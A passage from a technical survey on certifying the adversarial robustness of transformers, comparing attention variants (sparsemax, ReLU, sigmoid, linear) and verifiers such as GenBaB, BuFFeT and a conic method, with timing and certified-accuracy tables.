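This takes one binary variable per score, or 200 in all, and removes the division by k as well.

Liao and colleagues instead sped up the search in two ways. First, they computed an interval for every attention weight in advance. A token's weight is largest when its own score is at its upper bound and all other scores are at their lower bounds, and smallest in the opposite case. These intervals were usually about a tenth as wide as the full range from 0 to 1. Second, they searched the smallest perturbations first and widened the search in steps, because adversarial examples tend to lie close to the original input. The table gives solving times for five inputs and perturbations of up to 0.05.

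| Method | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain encoding | 2,367 s | 3,603 s |
| Intervals, without the sparsemax rule | 1,704 s | 3,605 s |
| Intervals, with the sparsemax rule | 950 s | 2,937 s |
| Outward search in steps of 0.01 | 794 s | 1,557 s |
| Outward search in steps of 0.005 | 278 s | 1,277 s |
| Sparsemax intervals and steps of 0.005 | 297 s | 1,413 s |
| Sparsemax intervals and steps of 0.01 | 223 s | 644 s |

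The best combination is about ten times faster than the plain encoding, and the true speedup is larger because the plain encoding hit the one-hour limit on at least one input. The ranking of the faster methods is uncertain because there were only five inputs, and the best step size varied between them. Still, several minutes on an 18-thread computer is slow for a network this small.

The verification is also not quite exact. Gurobi has numerical tolerances, and the encoding excludes inputs for which the quantity in a threshold test lies between 0 and 0.000001, so verification would miss any counterexample in that gap.

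### Transformers that were less robust than simpler networks

Exact radii allow architectures to be compared without the risk that one only looks worse because its bounds are looser. Liao and colleagues compared a transformer with a feed-forward network on 60 inputs that both classified correctly, limiting the sum of all changes to 0.03. The transformer had the larger radius on 26 inputs and the smaller one on 32, with two ties. On some inputs the solver ran out of time and gave only a lower limit for the transformer's radius, but that limit was already larger than the feed-forward network's radius. This split is no evidence of a difference, since 58 coin tosses would give a result at least this uneven about half the time.

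They then trained five networks of each type and tested each network on 20 inputs at a radius of 0.01. The feed-forward networks were robust on all 100 inputs, but the transformers on only 69. On the other 31, the transformers' average radius was 0.0041. The difference is large, and loose bounds can't explain it because the solver found counterexamples. But the 100 transformer results come from only five networks, and as few as two that happened to train badly could account for all 31 failures. The near tie in the 60-input comparison suggests that individual networks do differ a lot.

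As Liao and colleagues say, the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that transformers are always more robust. They cite tests on images in which transformers were more robust. The experiment can't show that transformers are less robust in general, because it used a network of 1,600 neurons, trained on one dataset and perturbed in a single time step. It also can't show this for softmax transformers on the same task, because the solver checked only sparsemax versions, and sparsemax is more sensitive to changes in the scores. When two or more tokens have positive weights, the Jacobian of sparsemax is a projection with norm 1, while the norm of softmax's Jacobian is at most 1/2.

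Scaling this encoding looks hopeless. GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens, and sorting one list of 1,024 scores would take over a million binary variables. The sorting-free encoding would need only 1,024 binary variables for that list, but GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads with up to 1,024 such lists each. It would also leave every product of uncertain quantities in the problem.

### Checking one circuit at a time

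Somani avoids the size problem by verifying only the part of a model that performs one task. The permitted operations include the piecewise-linear functions listed earlier, thresholds, selecting the largest few values, and choosing among finitely many linear cases. Sparsemax replaces softmax, and LeakyReLU replaces GELU, the smooth activation function in GPT-2. LeakyReLU returns x for positive x and αx for negative x, where α is a fixed slope.

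In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Somani trained the small BandNorm model described earlier on two tasks, closing a quotation with the right kind of mark and closing a bracket with the right kind of bracket. The model had a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Somani treated its components as a graph, set connections to zero, and kept only those needed for each task, which together are called a circuit. The quotation circuit had three connections and the bracket circuit had six.

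For each circuit, the solver proved four properties over 128 possible sequences:

- The circuit chooses the same token as a simple reference program on every sequence.
- Changing tokens that shouldn't matter never changes the choice.
- For every connection in the circuit, there is some sequence on which removing it changes the choice.
- No small change to the circuit's final internal vector alters the choice.

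A computer can check the first property by running all 128 sequences, as Somani concedes. The last property needs the solver because it covers infinitely many vectors, although the perturbation enters only after attention. None of the properties covers the full vocabulary or longer sequences. Somani selected the circuit to solve the task rather than to match the original model, so it may solve the task differently than the model does.

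Somani trained a model of GPT-2 Small's size with the same components to measure how much they hurt performance. Sparsemax alone raised the loss on OpenWebText from 3.134 to 3.197, which means the model gives the correct token a probability about 6% lower, on geometric average. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from 53.0 to 55.7 on Wikipedia text. Adding BandNorm and LeakyReLU raised the OpenWebText loss to 3.330, mostly because of BandNorm. When Somani instead removed normalization after training, as described earlier, doing without softmax, GELU and normalization raised the loss by only about 0.07 in total.

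Direct verification failed at this size because of the products and the many possible sets of tokens with positive weight. A revised version from July 2026 removes the products by replacing attention in the selected part of the model with a symbolic program, which picks tokens by fixed rules about their identity and position. Somani then retrained a few of the surrounding weights. The resulting quotation circuit has three connections. For a given prompt, the circuit reduces to exact arithmetic with fractions, and checking 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds in total.

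All four properties hold for this circuit, but only on those 1,280 prompts, which include the ones Somani used to build it. An earlier circuit had failed on one held-out test prompt. The proof covers a model that Somani altered to make the proof possible, and it doesn't carry over to the original GPT-2. It also assumes exact arithmetic, while a computer running the model rounds.

### What a proof about a surrogate covers

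If a circuit contains softmax or too many products, Somani trains a small ReLU network to imitate it and gives this surrogate to the solver instead. The goal is to find out whether a short program describes what the circuit does. The argument has three links, each over the same finite list of inputs:

| Link | How Somani establishes it |
|---|---|
| The program and the surrogate choose the same token | the solver proves it |
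| The surrogate and the circuit choose the same token | running every input |
| The circuit and the full model choose the same token | running every input |

The solver proves results only about the surrogate. With the second link, the program also describes the circuit on the listed inputs, and with the third link, it describes the full model. If Somani checks the second link on only a sample of inputs, the conclusion is not proved for the rest. A surrogate can't support a robustness certificate for the circuit, because two functions that agree on every listed input may differ on the inputs between them.

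Somani applied the method to two behaviours. For bracket counting, the solver proved that a short program matched the surrogate everywhere. For quotation marks, the best program agreed with the circuit on every example in the dataset, but the solver found a counterexample consisting of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program chose a double quotation mark, while the circuit and the surrogate chose a single one. Such counterexamples are useful even without a proof, because one can check them by running the original circuit.

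### ReLU attention

Sparsemax still ties all the weights together through τ. A simpler option is to stop requiring that the weights add up to one. Wortsman, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers*, divide by the number of tokens n instead:

aᵢⱼ = max(0, sᵢⱼ)/n

Each weight now depends on a single score, and n is known. A solver needs one binary variable per score and no threshold, and bound propagation can use its ordinary ReLU bounds. With two tokens and scores between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0 and 0.5, so the intervals allow a total of up to 1, which is reached when both scores are 1. For softmax, the same calculation gave an impossible total of 1.76. The verifier must still handle the product of queries and keys and the product of weights and values. The weights have no upper limit, so large scores produce large outputs, and a verifier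 can no longer assume that the output is an average of the values.

Wortsman and colleagues trained small to large vision transformers on ImageNet-21k. For the same amount of computation, ReLU attention matched softmax or came close. Dividing by n was important, and earlier attempts without it had lost accuracy. Several other functions did about as well as ReLU, but using the raw scores reduced accuracy. The main experiments normalized queries and keys, which would bring back the division that verifiers handle badly. Removing the normalization made little difference at the sizes they tested, though they warn that it may matter in larger models.

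The evidence outside image recognition is weaker. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024) report in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* that ReLU attention was unstable and less accurate in speech recognition.

### Sigmoid attention

Ramapuram and colleagues use a sigmoid in place of ReLU:

aᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + exp(−sᵢⱼ − b)), with b = −log n

The bias b keeps the weights near 1/n when the scores are near zero. Each weight depends on only one score, as with ReLU, and cannot exceed 1. Bound propagation can enclose the sigmoid between lines, as it does tanh. The sigmoid helps exact encoding much less, because it still contains an exponential and the result of Isac and colleagues applies directly to sigmoids.

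Neither function gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant, and sparsemax doesn't either. The table shows a repeat of the earlier test with the one-dimensional tokens 0, t and −t and weights of 1. It gives the rate at which the first token's output changes with that token's value.

| Attention weights | Rate of change | t = 1 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | (1 + 2t²)/3 | 1 | 67 |
| Sparsemax | 1/3 + 2t² | 2.3 | 200 |
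| ReLU divided by n | t²/3 | 0.33 | 33 |
| Sigmoid with b = −log n | 1/4 + 3t²/8 | 0.63 | 38 |

For tokens within a distance R of the origin, Ramapuram and colleagues do prove a bound for sigmoid attention:

L ≤ ‖W_V‖ · (σ_max + 2σ′_max ‖A‖R²)

Here A is the product of the query and key matrices, scaled as before, and σ_max and σ′_max are n times the sigmoid's largest value and steepest slope over the possible scores. They contrast this bound with softmax attention's sensitivity, which grows exponentially with R² for some sequences. But Yudin and colleagues' bound for softmax grows only like √N · R², so those sequences must be exponentially long. For a sequence of ordinary length, the sigmoid bound is lower only when R is small. With 197 tokens and the head from the earlier comparison, the sigmoid bound is 1.4 and the softmax bound is 1.8 for R = 1, but for R = 8 they are about 970 and 239.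 In direct measurements, sigmoid attention had smaller Jacobian norms than softmax, and both stayed well below their theoretical bounds.

*Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), which tests sigmoid attention in models of single-cell biology, makes the stronger claim that the local Lipschitz constant of softmax itself grows exponentially with the largest score. This cannot be true, because Nair's upper bound on that constant is 1/2.

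Researchers have measured accuracy with sigmoid attention in much larger models than with sparsemax. Ramapuram and colleagues trained language models with one and seven billion parameters and averaged their scores on nine English-language tests.

| Parameters | Sequence length | Extra normalization | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,048 | no | 49.4% | 49.5% |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | no | 49.2% | 48.2% |
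| 1 billion | 4,096 | yes | 49.4% | 50.2% |
| 7 billion | 4,096 | yes | 59.0% | 59.6% |

With longer sequences, training became slightly unstable, and sigmoid attention fell a point behind softmax. Normalizing the output of attention fixed this, but it adds the kind of division that makes verification harder. In speech recognition, sigmoid attention got 2.4% of words wrong on clean recordings, against 2.3% for softmax, but some models had spikes in the loss unless they normalized queries and keys. Image classifiers trained well without that step. They lost about 1% accuracy without a learned scaling factor on each branch, but this factor is linear, so it doesn't make verification harder.

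Nobody appears to have published certified radii for ReLU or sigmoid attention. A small vision transformer with ReLU attention and centring-only normalization would be the natural first test, since its only nonlinear operations would be ReLU and products.

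## Does linear attention make verification easier?

Unlike ReLU and sigmoid attention, linear attention applies no nonlinear function to the scores. In its simplest form it is a polynomial in the input, so it has no exponential or division, but it still multiplies uncertain quantities together. Researchers have verified polynomial networks of degrees two and four almost exactly, but a stack of attention layers has a much higher degree.

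### With and without a denominator

Without softmax, attention is a product of three matrices. Divided by the number of tokens N, as in ReLU attention, the output for token i is

oᵢ = (sᵢ₁v₁ + … + sᵢNvN)/N

The queries, keys and values are all linear in the tokens, so every output is a sum of products of three input numbers, which is a cubic polynomial.

The products (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal, but the second doesn't require a score for each pair of tokens, so the number of multiplications grows linearly with the length of the sequence. This gives linear attention its name. For 1,024 tokens and a head of dimension 64, each of the two steps takes 4.2 million multiplications instead of 67 million. Having fewer multiplications also helps a verifier, because each one combines two uncertain quantities. Softmax prevents the reordering because it is applied to the individual scores.

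Another form of linear attention keeps a denominator. It passes queries and keys through a function φ with non-negative outputs and makes the weights sum to one:

aᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ/(wᵢ₁ + … + wᵢN), where wᵢⱼ = φ(qᵢ) · φ(kⱼ)

The output is again an average of the values, but the verifier has to divide by a quantity that depends on every token. If φ is ReLU, that quantity can be zero. Another common φ equals exp(x) for negative x, so the verifier must handle an exponential again. An exact solver can avoid the division by requiring that the output times the denominator equal the numerator, but this adds one more product.

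### The one-dimensional case

Suppose again that each token is a single number and all weights equal 1. In the form without a denominator, each output is the token times the mean square of all tokens:

fᵢ = xᵢ · (x₁² + … + xN²)/N

The table compares the true range with the result of interval arithmetic for two tokens.

| Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Quantity | True range | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
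| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | f₁ | 0.729 to 1.331 | 0.729 to 1.331 |
| −0.1 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.2 | f₁ | −0.0025 to 0.008 | −0.004 to 0.008 |
| 1.9 to 2.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | f₁ − f₂ | 1.93 to 3.13 | 1.11 to 3.91 |

Interval arithmetic is exact in the first row because all the numbers are positive and the output rises with both tokens. In the second row, it uses −0.1 for x₁ in one place and 0.2 in another. The third row is closest to a real verification problem because, like a margin, it is the difference between two outputs. Both outputs contain the same mean square, but interval arithmetic uses a small value for it in f₁ and a large value in f₂, so the computed range is more than twice as wide as the true one.

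Removing softmax doesn't make attention Lipschitz. The derivative of the output fᵢ with respect to the token xᵢ is the mean square of the tokens plus 2xᵢ²/N, which is unbounded. For the tokens 0, t and −t, the derivative at the first token is 2t²/3, or about 67 at t = 10, almost the same as for softmax attention. Doubling all tokens multiplies every output by eight, while with softmax the largest possible output doubles.

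The picture is better if every token lies within a distance R of the origin. Moving a token changes its query, key and value, and each of these three effects contributes at most ‖W_V‖ · ‖A‖ · R² to the Lipschitz constant, with A = W_Q W_Kᵀ/√dₖ as before. So

L ≤ 3 · ‖W_V‖ · ‖A‖ · R²

This bound doesn't depend on the number of tokens. For the head from the earlier comparison, it is 0.375 at R = 1 and 24 at R = 8, while the best softmax bounds were 1.8 and 239. The smaller bound again comes with less selective attention. No token can get a weight above ‖A‖R²/N, so putting half the weight on one of 197 tokens requires ‖A‖R² to be at least 98.5, which raises the bound to about 296.

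### Why the products are the hard part

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* traces the difficulty of verifying a softmax head to the scores. If each score can vary independently within an interval and the values are fixed, a program can find the exact worst case in little more than the time it takes to sort the tokens. But if a query and a key both vary within boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens.

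The proof uses the maximum-cut problem, which is to split the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A suitable choice of weights makes the largest possible score equal to a fixed multiple of the largest cut. Softmax output increases with the score, so anyone who could find the largest output could also solve the maximum-cut problem. The theorem covers softmax heads, but the construction also works for linear attention without a denominator, where the output can be the same score times a fixed value.

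Both kinds of attention are easier to verify if the query is fixed, because each score then depends on a single token. In linear attention, the output is a sum of terms that a verifier can maximize one token at a time. For softmax attention, the paper gives an efficient exact method. Linear attention removes the need to bound softmax, but it doesn't make the hard cases easy.

### Verifying polynomial networks

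The closest tested case is a family of image classifiers without activation functions. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, verified networks that start with a linear map of the input z and then repeatedly multiply by further linear maps, coordinate by coordinate:

x⁽ⁿ⁾ = (Wₙᵀz + 1) ∗ x⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾

Each step raises the degree of the polynomial by one. Like attention, these networks multiply several linear functions of the same input.

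Their verifier looks for the minimum of the margin g over a box in which each coordinate zᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. A polynomial can have many local minima, so the verifier replaces g with a function that has none besides the global one:

g(z) + α · Σ (zᵢ − lᵢ)(zᵢ − uᵢ)

The added terms are never positive inside the box, so the new function never exceeds g. If α is at least half the size of the most negative curvature of g, the new function is convex. Gradient descent then finds its minimum, which is a lower bound on the margin.

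This works well on the earlier product of q = 1 + t and k = 1 − t, which equals 1 − t². Its curvature is −2, so α = 1 is enough, and adding t² − 1 turns the product into the constant 0, which is its true minimum. Applying the same method to the negative of the product gives the true maximum of 1, where interval arithmetic gave 4.

In general, the bound is too low by at most α/4 times the sum of the squared widths of the box. Halving all widths divides this error by four. If the bound is not positive and gradient descent on g itself finds no counterexample, the verifier splits the box in half along its widest side and tries again. With enough time, it finds the global minimum to any desired accuracy.

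The table compares certified accuracy under three ways of computing bounds. The zonotope method, DeepT-Fast, comes from a verifier for transformers. It represents each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of uncertain terms shared between values, which preserves some of the dependence between them. The last column gives an upper limit on certified accuracy, found by attacking the models. The STL10 row covers only 360 images, all colour photographs of 96 by 96 pixels.

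| Dataset, degree | Largest pixel change | Clean accuracy | Intervals | Zonotopes | Convex bounds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 | 0.015 | 98.6% | 0% | 91.3% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| MNIST, 4 | 0.026 | 98.6% | 0% | 59.7% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 1/255 | 63.5% | 0% | 23.3% | 44.4% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 2/255 | 63.5% | 0% | 1.4% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 1/255 | 62.6% | 0% | 19.5% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
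| CIFAR-10, 4 | 2/255 | 62.6% | 0% | 0.5% | 16.5% | 30.5% |
| STL10, 4 | 1/255 | 38.1% | 0% | 14.7% | 21.7% | 21.9% |

Interval bounds certified nothing, while the convex bounds came within two points of the upper limit in most rows but were slow. Verifying the degree-four network on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 took 275 seconds with convex bounds, compared with 2 seconds with zonotopes. On STL10, the convex bounds took 2,481 seconds. A general solver can also verify small networks of degree two. Gurobi matched the new verifier's results on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 but took 250 seconds instead of 1, and it ran out of memory on STL10.

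Degree is the main obstacle to using this method on transformers. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the gap to the upper limit was 2 points for the degree-two network and 14 for the degree-four network, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that their method doesn't scale to high degrees. One layer of linear attention has degree 3, two have degree 9, and twelve have degree 531,441, even if everything between them is linear. Ordinary feed-forward parts are also a problem because ReLU has a kink, and the method needs a function with well-defined curvature everywhere. Softmax meets that condition, so convex bounds could in principle work for softmax attention too, but a polynomial's curvature is easier to bound.

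A different verifier handled higher degrees on a simpler kind of polynomial. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) ran α,β-CROWN on networks with 100 inputs and one hidden layer, whose activation function raises each value to a fixed power. It certified all five test cases at every even degree from 2 to 16 within the five-minute limit. At degrees 18, 20 and 22, it certified four, three and two of the five, respectively.

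### Direct tests of linear attention

Troxell and colleagues also built 18 small problems with normalized linear attention. Each token has one dominant key, whose weight before normalization is at least ρ times the combined weight of all the others. After normalization, that key has at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the total weight, or 90% for ρ = 9, so the output stays close to that key's value. A large enough margin guarantees robustness, so the right answer is known in advance.

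Of five verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved all 18 linear-attention problems, in 96 and 70 seconds on average. The other three didn't support the required operations. One of them, PyRAT, proved all 17 problems in a similar softmax set, so existing software may handle softmax attention, the more common kind, better even where its algebra is harder. The running times don't show which kind is easier to verify, because the two sets differ in size and in the perturbations allowed. The linear-attention problems had only two to six tokens of at most 12 numbers each, and their weights were constructed instead of trained.

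*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) studies how hard it is to compute the exact certified radius for linear attention without a denominator. This radius is the distance from the input to the nearest point where two classes have equal scores, and the candidates for that point are solutions of a system of polynomial equations. To find all the solutions, a program starts from a similar system whose solutions are known and tracks them as it gradually changes that system into the one it needs to solve. It then discards the complex solutions and keeps the real one nearest the input.

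The table gives the number of candidates, including complex ones, as a measure of the work. Each count is for two tokens and the most general attention layer tested at that size.

| Numbers per token | Linear attention | General cubic polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 45 |
| 3 | 143 | 189 |
| 4 | 479 | 765 |
| 5 | 1,155 | 3,069 |

The special structure of attention reduces the work, and more so at larger sizes. Width matters more than sequence length. Five tokens of two numbers each have at most 117 candidates, compared with 1,155 for two tokens of five numbers each. Low rank helps even more, leaving only 20 candidates for two tokens of five numbers when the attention matrix has rank 1 and each token has one output coordinate. The counts could be slightly low, because the search stops when it no longer finds new solutions. These examples have only ten input numbers, while an MNIST image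 has 784 pixels.

Certificates for trained models with linear attention are hard to find, and so are certificates for state-space models such as Mamba, which replace attention with a recurrent state. The algebra gives some idea of what to expect. In a language model, linear attention can add each token's key-value product to a running matrix S and multiply the query by it:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

A state-space model also multiplies the old state by a decay factor at each step. In Mamba, this factor comes from an exponential and depends on the current token. The contribution of the first of 1,000 tokens is therefore multiplied by 999 uncertain factors, and the number of factors grows with the length of the text. However, factors well below 1 would shrink old perturbations, which could help a Lipschitz certificate.

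### What happens to accuracy

An early result from image recognition is encouraging. Abbasi Koohpayegani and Pirsiavash (*SimA*, 2022) divided each coordinate of the queries and keys by the sum of its absolute values over all tokens, then multiplied the query, key and value matrices without softmax. They trained five vision transformers on ImageNet-1K with this attention and with softmax attention.

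| Network | Accuracy with softmax | Accuracy with SimA |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| XCiT-S12/16 | 82.0% | 82.1% |
| XCiT-T24/16 | 79.4% | 79.8% |
| XCiT-T12/8 | 79.7% | 79.4% |
| CvT-13 | 81.6% | 81.4% |

Replacing GELU with ReLU in the DeiT-S version left accuracy at 79.6%. But SimA isn't a polynomial, because it divides by sums that depend on the input. Those sums can be close to zero, so SimA has no finite Lipschitz constant either. The division may also help accuracy, since Wortsman and colleagues' vision transformers did worse with raw scores, which give the cubic form.

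A stronger reason to use linear attention in language models is that its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. A head of dimension 64 needs a running matrix of 4,096 numbers, whereas softmax attention stores 128 numbers for every earlier token, or 12.8 million after 100,000 tokens. Some language models still use softmax attention in part of the network. For example, MiniMax-01, a large language model from 2025, uses linear attention in seven of every eight layers and softmax attention in the eighth.

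A likely reason is that linear attention is poor at picking out one token among many. Suppose the right token has a score of 20 and 10,000 others have a score of 10. Softmax gives the right token 69% of the weight. Weights proportional to the scores, as in linear attention, give it 0.02%, and multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change that share. Linear attention can avoid this if the other keys are perpendicular to the query, but a 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 mutually perpendicular keys. A verifier for a hybrid model still has to bound softmax in the layers where attention is most selective.

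## Do better verifiers make the architectural changes unnecessary?

Most deployed transformers still use softmax, dot products and normalization that involves division, so some researchers improve the verifier instead of changing the model. Since 2021, they have certified several times more inputs, or several times larger radii, on small transformers. But none of the verifiers below has certified the predictions of a complete model as large as GPT-2 Small, and some attention heads provably cannot be verified efficiently.

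### The case for leaving the model alone

A certificate for a modified model doesn't cover the original, because the two may agree at an input x₀ and still disagree at a point nearby. The proof would carry over if the two models' class scores differed by less than half the proved margin everywhere in the perturbation set. But to establish that, a verifier would have to bound the original model, which the modification was meant to avoid.

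Modifying a model also takes retraining and often lowers accuracy. A better verifier does neither, and it works on networks that already exist.

### Zonotopes and interval splitting

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, whose zonotope bounds Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried on polynomial networks. These bounds share uncertain terms between values, so opposite effects of a perturbation can cancel.

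*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GenBaB, a verifier that combines linear bounds with a search. If the bounds fail to prove the property, GenBaB splits the interval of one internal value in two and tries each half separately. This helps because lines fit a curve more closely on a shorter interval. For a product of a query and a key, halving the range of the query halves the worst error of the bounding plane. GenBaB keeps splitting until it has proved every piece or run out of time. Most earlier verifiers split only ReLUs, which are linear on either side of zero, but GenBaB can also split the inputs of products, divisions and exponentials.

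The test used four vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and each pixel value could change by up to 1/255. Shi, Jin and colleagues removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and those for which an attack succeeded, then kept at most 100 of the rest for each model. The table gives the number of images that each method verified within 300 seconds.

| Layers | Heads | Images | DeepT | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB |
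|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 49 |
| 1 | 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 72 |
| 2 | 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 56 |

GenBaB verified 242 of the 300 images, and DeepT verified 2. DeepT's result probably understates its ability, because the selection left out every image that was easy for a related method. GenBaB verified 235 when it split only the ReLUs, so also splitting the operations in attention and normalization added just seven.

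Shi, Jin and colleagues also had to train these models on adversarial examples, because networks trained without them are so easy to fool that they can be verified only for much smaller perturbations.

### Tighter bounds on softmax

Vertex-Softmax, from Rezazadeh and Davoodi, computes the exact worst case of softmax for given score intervals. Suppose each token has a fixed coefficient that measures how much attention to that token raises the margin. The worst case is then the smallest possible average of the coefficients, weighted by softmax. Raising one score while the others stay fixed moves this average in only one direction, so some minimum has every score at an end of its interval. There, the tokens with the smallest coefficients have their highest scores, and the others have their lowest. After sorting the coefficients, the program only has to find where to switch from high to low,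 which leaves n + 1 candidates for n tokens.

For three tokens with coefficients 1, 2 and 5 and scores between −1 and 1, the four candidates for the minimum are 2.67, 1.53, 1.72 and 2.67, so the exact minimum is 1.53. A verifier that bounds the three weights separately gets a lower bound of 0.51, although no weighted average of 1, 2 and 5 can be below 1.

The earlier test on handwritten zeros and ones used this method with 16 image patches. With 49 patches, the method raised the certified share from 46.5% to 92.5%, again for pixel changes of up to 0.03. The gains were smaller on harder tasks. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, the share rose from 3.3% to 12.9%. For a complete transformer block trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, certified accuracy at 0.02 rose from 5.6% to 14.0%, and accuracy on unaltered images was 70.8%.

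The softmax calculation takes about 0.0002 seconds per image. But in a complete block, the verifier must also compute bounds on the scores, the values and the later layers, which raised the total from 0.11 to 1.13 seconds. On very small test cases, most of the remaining looseness came from the value bounds and the layers after attention.

### Tighter bounds on products

Liu and colleagues work on the products instead. Two planes bound a product from above, and any blend of them is also a valid bound:

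(1 − α) · plane₁ + α · plane₂, with α between 0 and 1

For the earlier product of q = 1 + t and k = 1 − t, the two planes are 2 + 2t and 2 − 2t. With t between −1 and 1, each plane has a maximum of 4, which is no better than interval arithmetic. Averaging the planes cancels the terms in t and gives an upper bound of 2, compared with the true maximum of 1.

Their verifier, BuFFeT, tunes α for every product by gradient descent to raise the proved margin. They tested it on sentiment classifiers with one word perturbed at a time. The largest increase in certified radius on any single task was a factor of 3.6 for six-layer models and about 2.7 for TinyBERT, a small four-layer version of BERT. One-layer models showed little or no gain. The average time per task on six-layer SST models rose from 11 to 974 seconds.

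Liu and colleagues compared BuFFeT with the 2020 verifier of Shi, Zhang and colleagues. But GenBaB had already used the same blend with a tunable α in 2024, so BuFFeT's gain over current verifiers is unknown. In a test on a three-layer model at a fixed radius, tuning α improved the proved margin by only 0.46% on average. A tighter softmax bound improved it by 1.18%, and both together by 1.61%.

A faster variant of BuFFeT picks one plane for each product by comparing how far the difference between the two planes can rise above zero with how far it can fall below. Both distances always equal the width of the query interval times the width of the key interval, so the published rule always produces a tie. The variant's gains of up to 1.8 times must depend on rounding or on how the program breaks ties.

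### Bounding a whole head at once

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* describes a method that handles softmax and the products together. It puts the token perturbations and the attention weights of one head into a single list and introduces a variable for the product of every two entries. The matrix of actual products never has a negative eigenvalue, so the method requires the same of the matrix of variables. This constraint links all the products and keeps the problem convex, so standard solvers can solve it. The solvers can also enforce, without approximation, that a weight is at least as large as its exponential. The reverse constraint isn't convex, so the method replaces the curve with a chord for that constraint.

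The error of this bound shrinks with the square of the perturbation. Halving a small perturbation roughly halves how far the head's output can move, but quarters the error.

The paper tests the method on all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, with perturbations proportional to the length of each token's vector. The table gives the median overestimate for heads given five tokens, as a share of the output range found by search.

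| Perturbation relative to token length | CROWN | CROWN with tuned slopes | Conic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 64% | 53% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The conic method gave tighter bounds in every comparison, but it is slow. It took a median of 22 seconds per head with five tokens and 382 seconds with 13, while CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds with five tokens, or 0.7 seconds with tuned slopes. At 382 seconds per head, running the conic method on all 144 heads would take 15 hours for one position in one prompt. This would still produce 144 separate bounds, which don't combine into a proof about the next word.

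### Which transformers the verifiers handled

| Verifier | Tested models | Layers | Tokens | Normalization | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepT, GenBaB | vision transformers | 1–2 | – | probably standard | yes |
| Vertex-Softmax | image classifiers | 1 | 16 or 49 | none | none reported |
| BuFFeT | sentiment classifiers | 1–6 | – | centring only | none reported |
| BuFFeT | TinyBERT | 4 | – | not stated | none reported |
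| Conic method | single heads of GPT-2 Small | 12 | 5–13 | standard, but outside the proof | no |

The DeepT and GenBaB row covers only the comparison by Shi, Jin and colleagues. They list squares and square roots among the operations in their vision transformers, which suggests that the models computed a standard deviation. If so, these are the only complete networks in the table known to divide by it, and they have at most two layers. BuFFeT's six-layer models use the normalization that Shi, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The conic method leaves GPT-2 unmodified, but the perturbations enter after normalization, so the proof doesn't involve the division.

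Progress in verifying complete, deeper transformers therefore still relies partly on a modified architecture. TinyBERT may be an exception, depending on its normalization.

### Why separate bounds add avoidable error

CROWN and related verifiers bound one operation at a time. If a perturbation has two coordinates, t₁ and t₂, and a Euclidean length of at most 1, then t₁² + t₂² can't exceed 1. A verifier that bounds the squares separately gets an upper bound of 1 for each and 2 for their sum, although no perturbation makes both squares that large.

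The excess grows with the number of coordinates. The variance in layer normalization averages 768 squares in GPT-2 Small. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* calculates that bounding these squares one by one overstates the quadratic part of the variance by a factor of 767. The paper proves that every method that bounds terms one by one gives the sum of their separate maxima instead of their joint maximum. The excess comes only from the curved part of a function, because these methods handle linear parts exactly. Tuning the slopes can't remove it. In the comparison on GPT-2 heads, up to 500 rounds of further tuning changed the median ratio between the two methods' errors by less than 0.1%.

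To measure the effect across layers, the paper perturbs one token at the input of a GPT-2 block and follows the change to a head in the next block. It then subtracts the linear part of the change and bounds the remainder. The theory predicts that separate bounds will overestimate this remainder by a factor of 33 to 722, with a median of 140. For perturbations of up to 0.1% of the token's length, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times looser than the theory predicts.

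The activation function in the feed-forward part and the products of attention weights and values together made up 79% to 92% of the excess, so layer normalization was at most a minor cause. But these perturbations were far too small to bring the standard deviation near zero, where dividing by it does the most damage.

Architectural changes can avoid some of this error. For example, centring-only normalization has no squares to bound. A verifier can also avoid it by treating several operations jointly, but so far the conic method does this only within a single attention head.

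### Which cases are hard for every verifier

No design can make a verifier both fast and tight on every head. The table adds lists of substitutes to the cases described earlier and shows how hard it is to find the exact worst case for one softmax head.

| What can vary | Difficulty |
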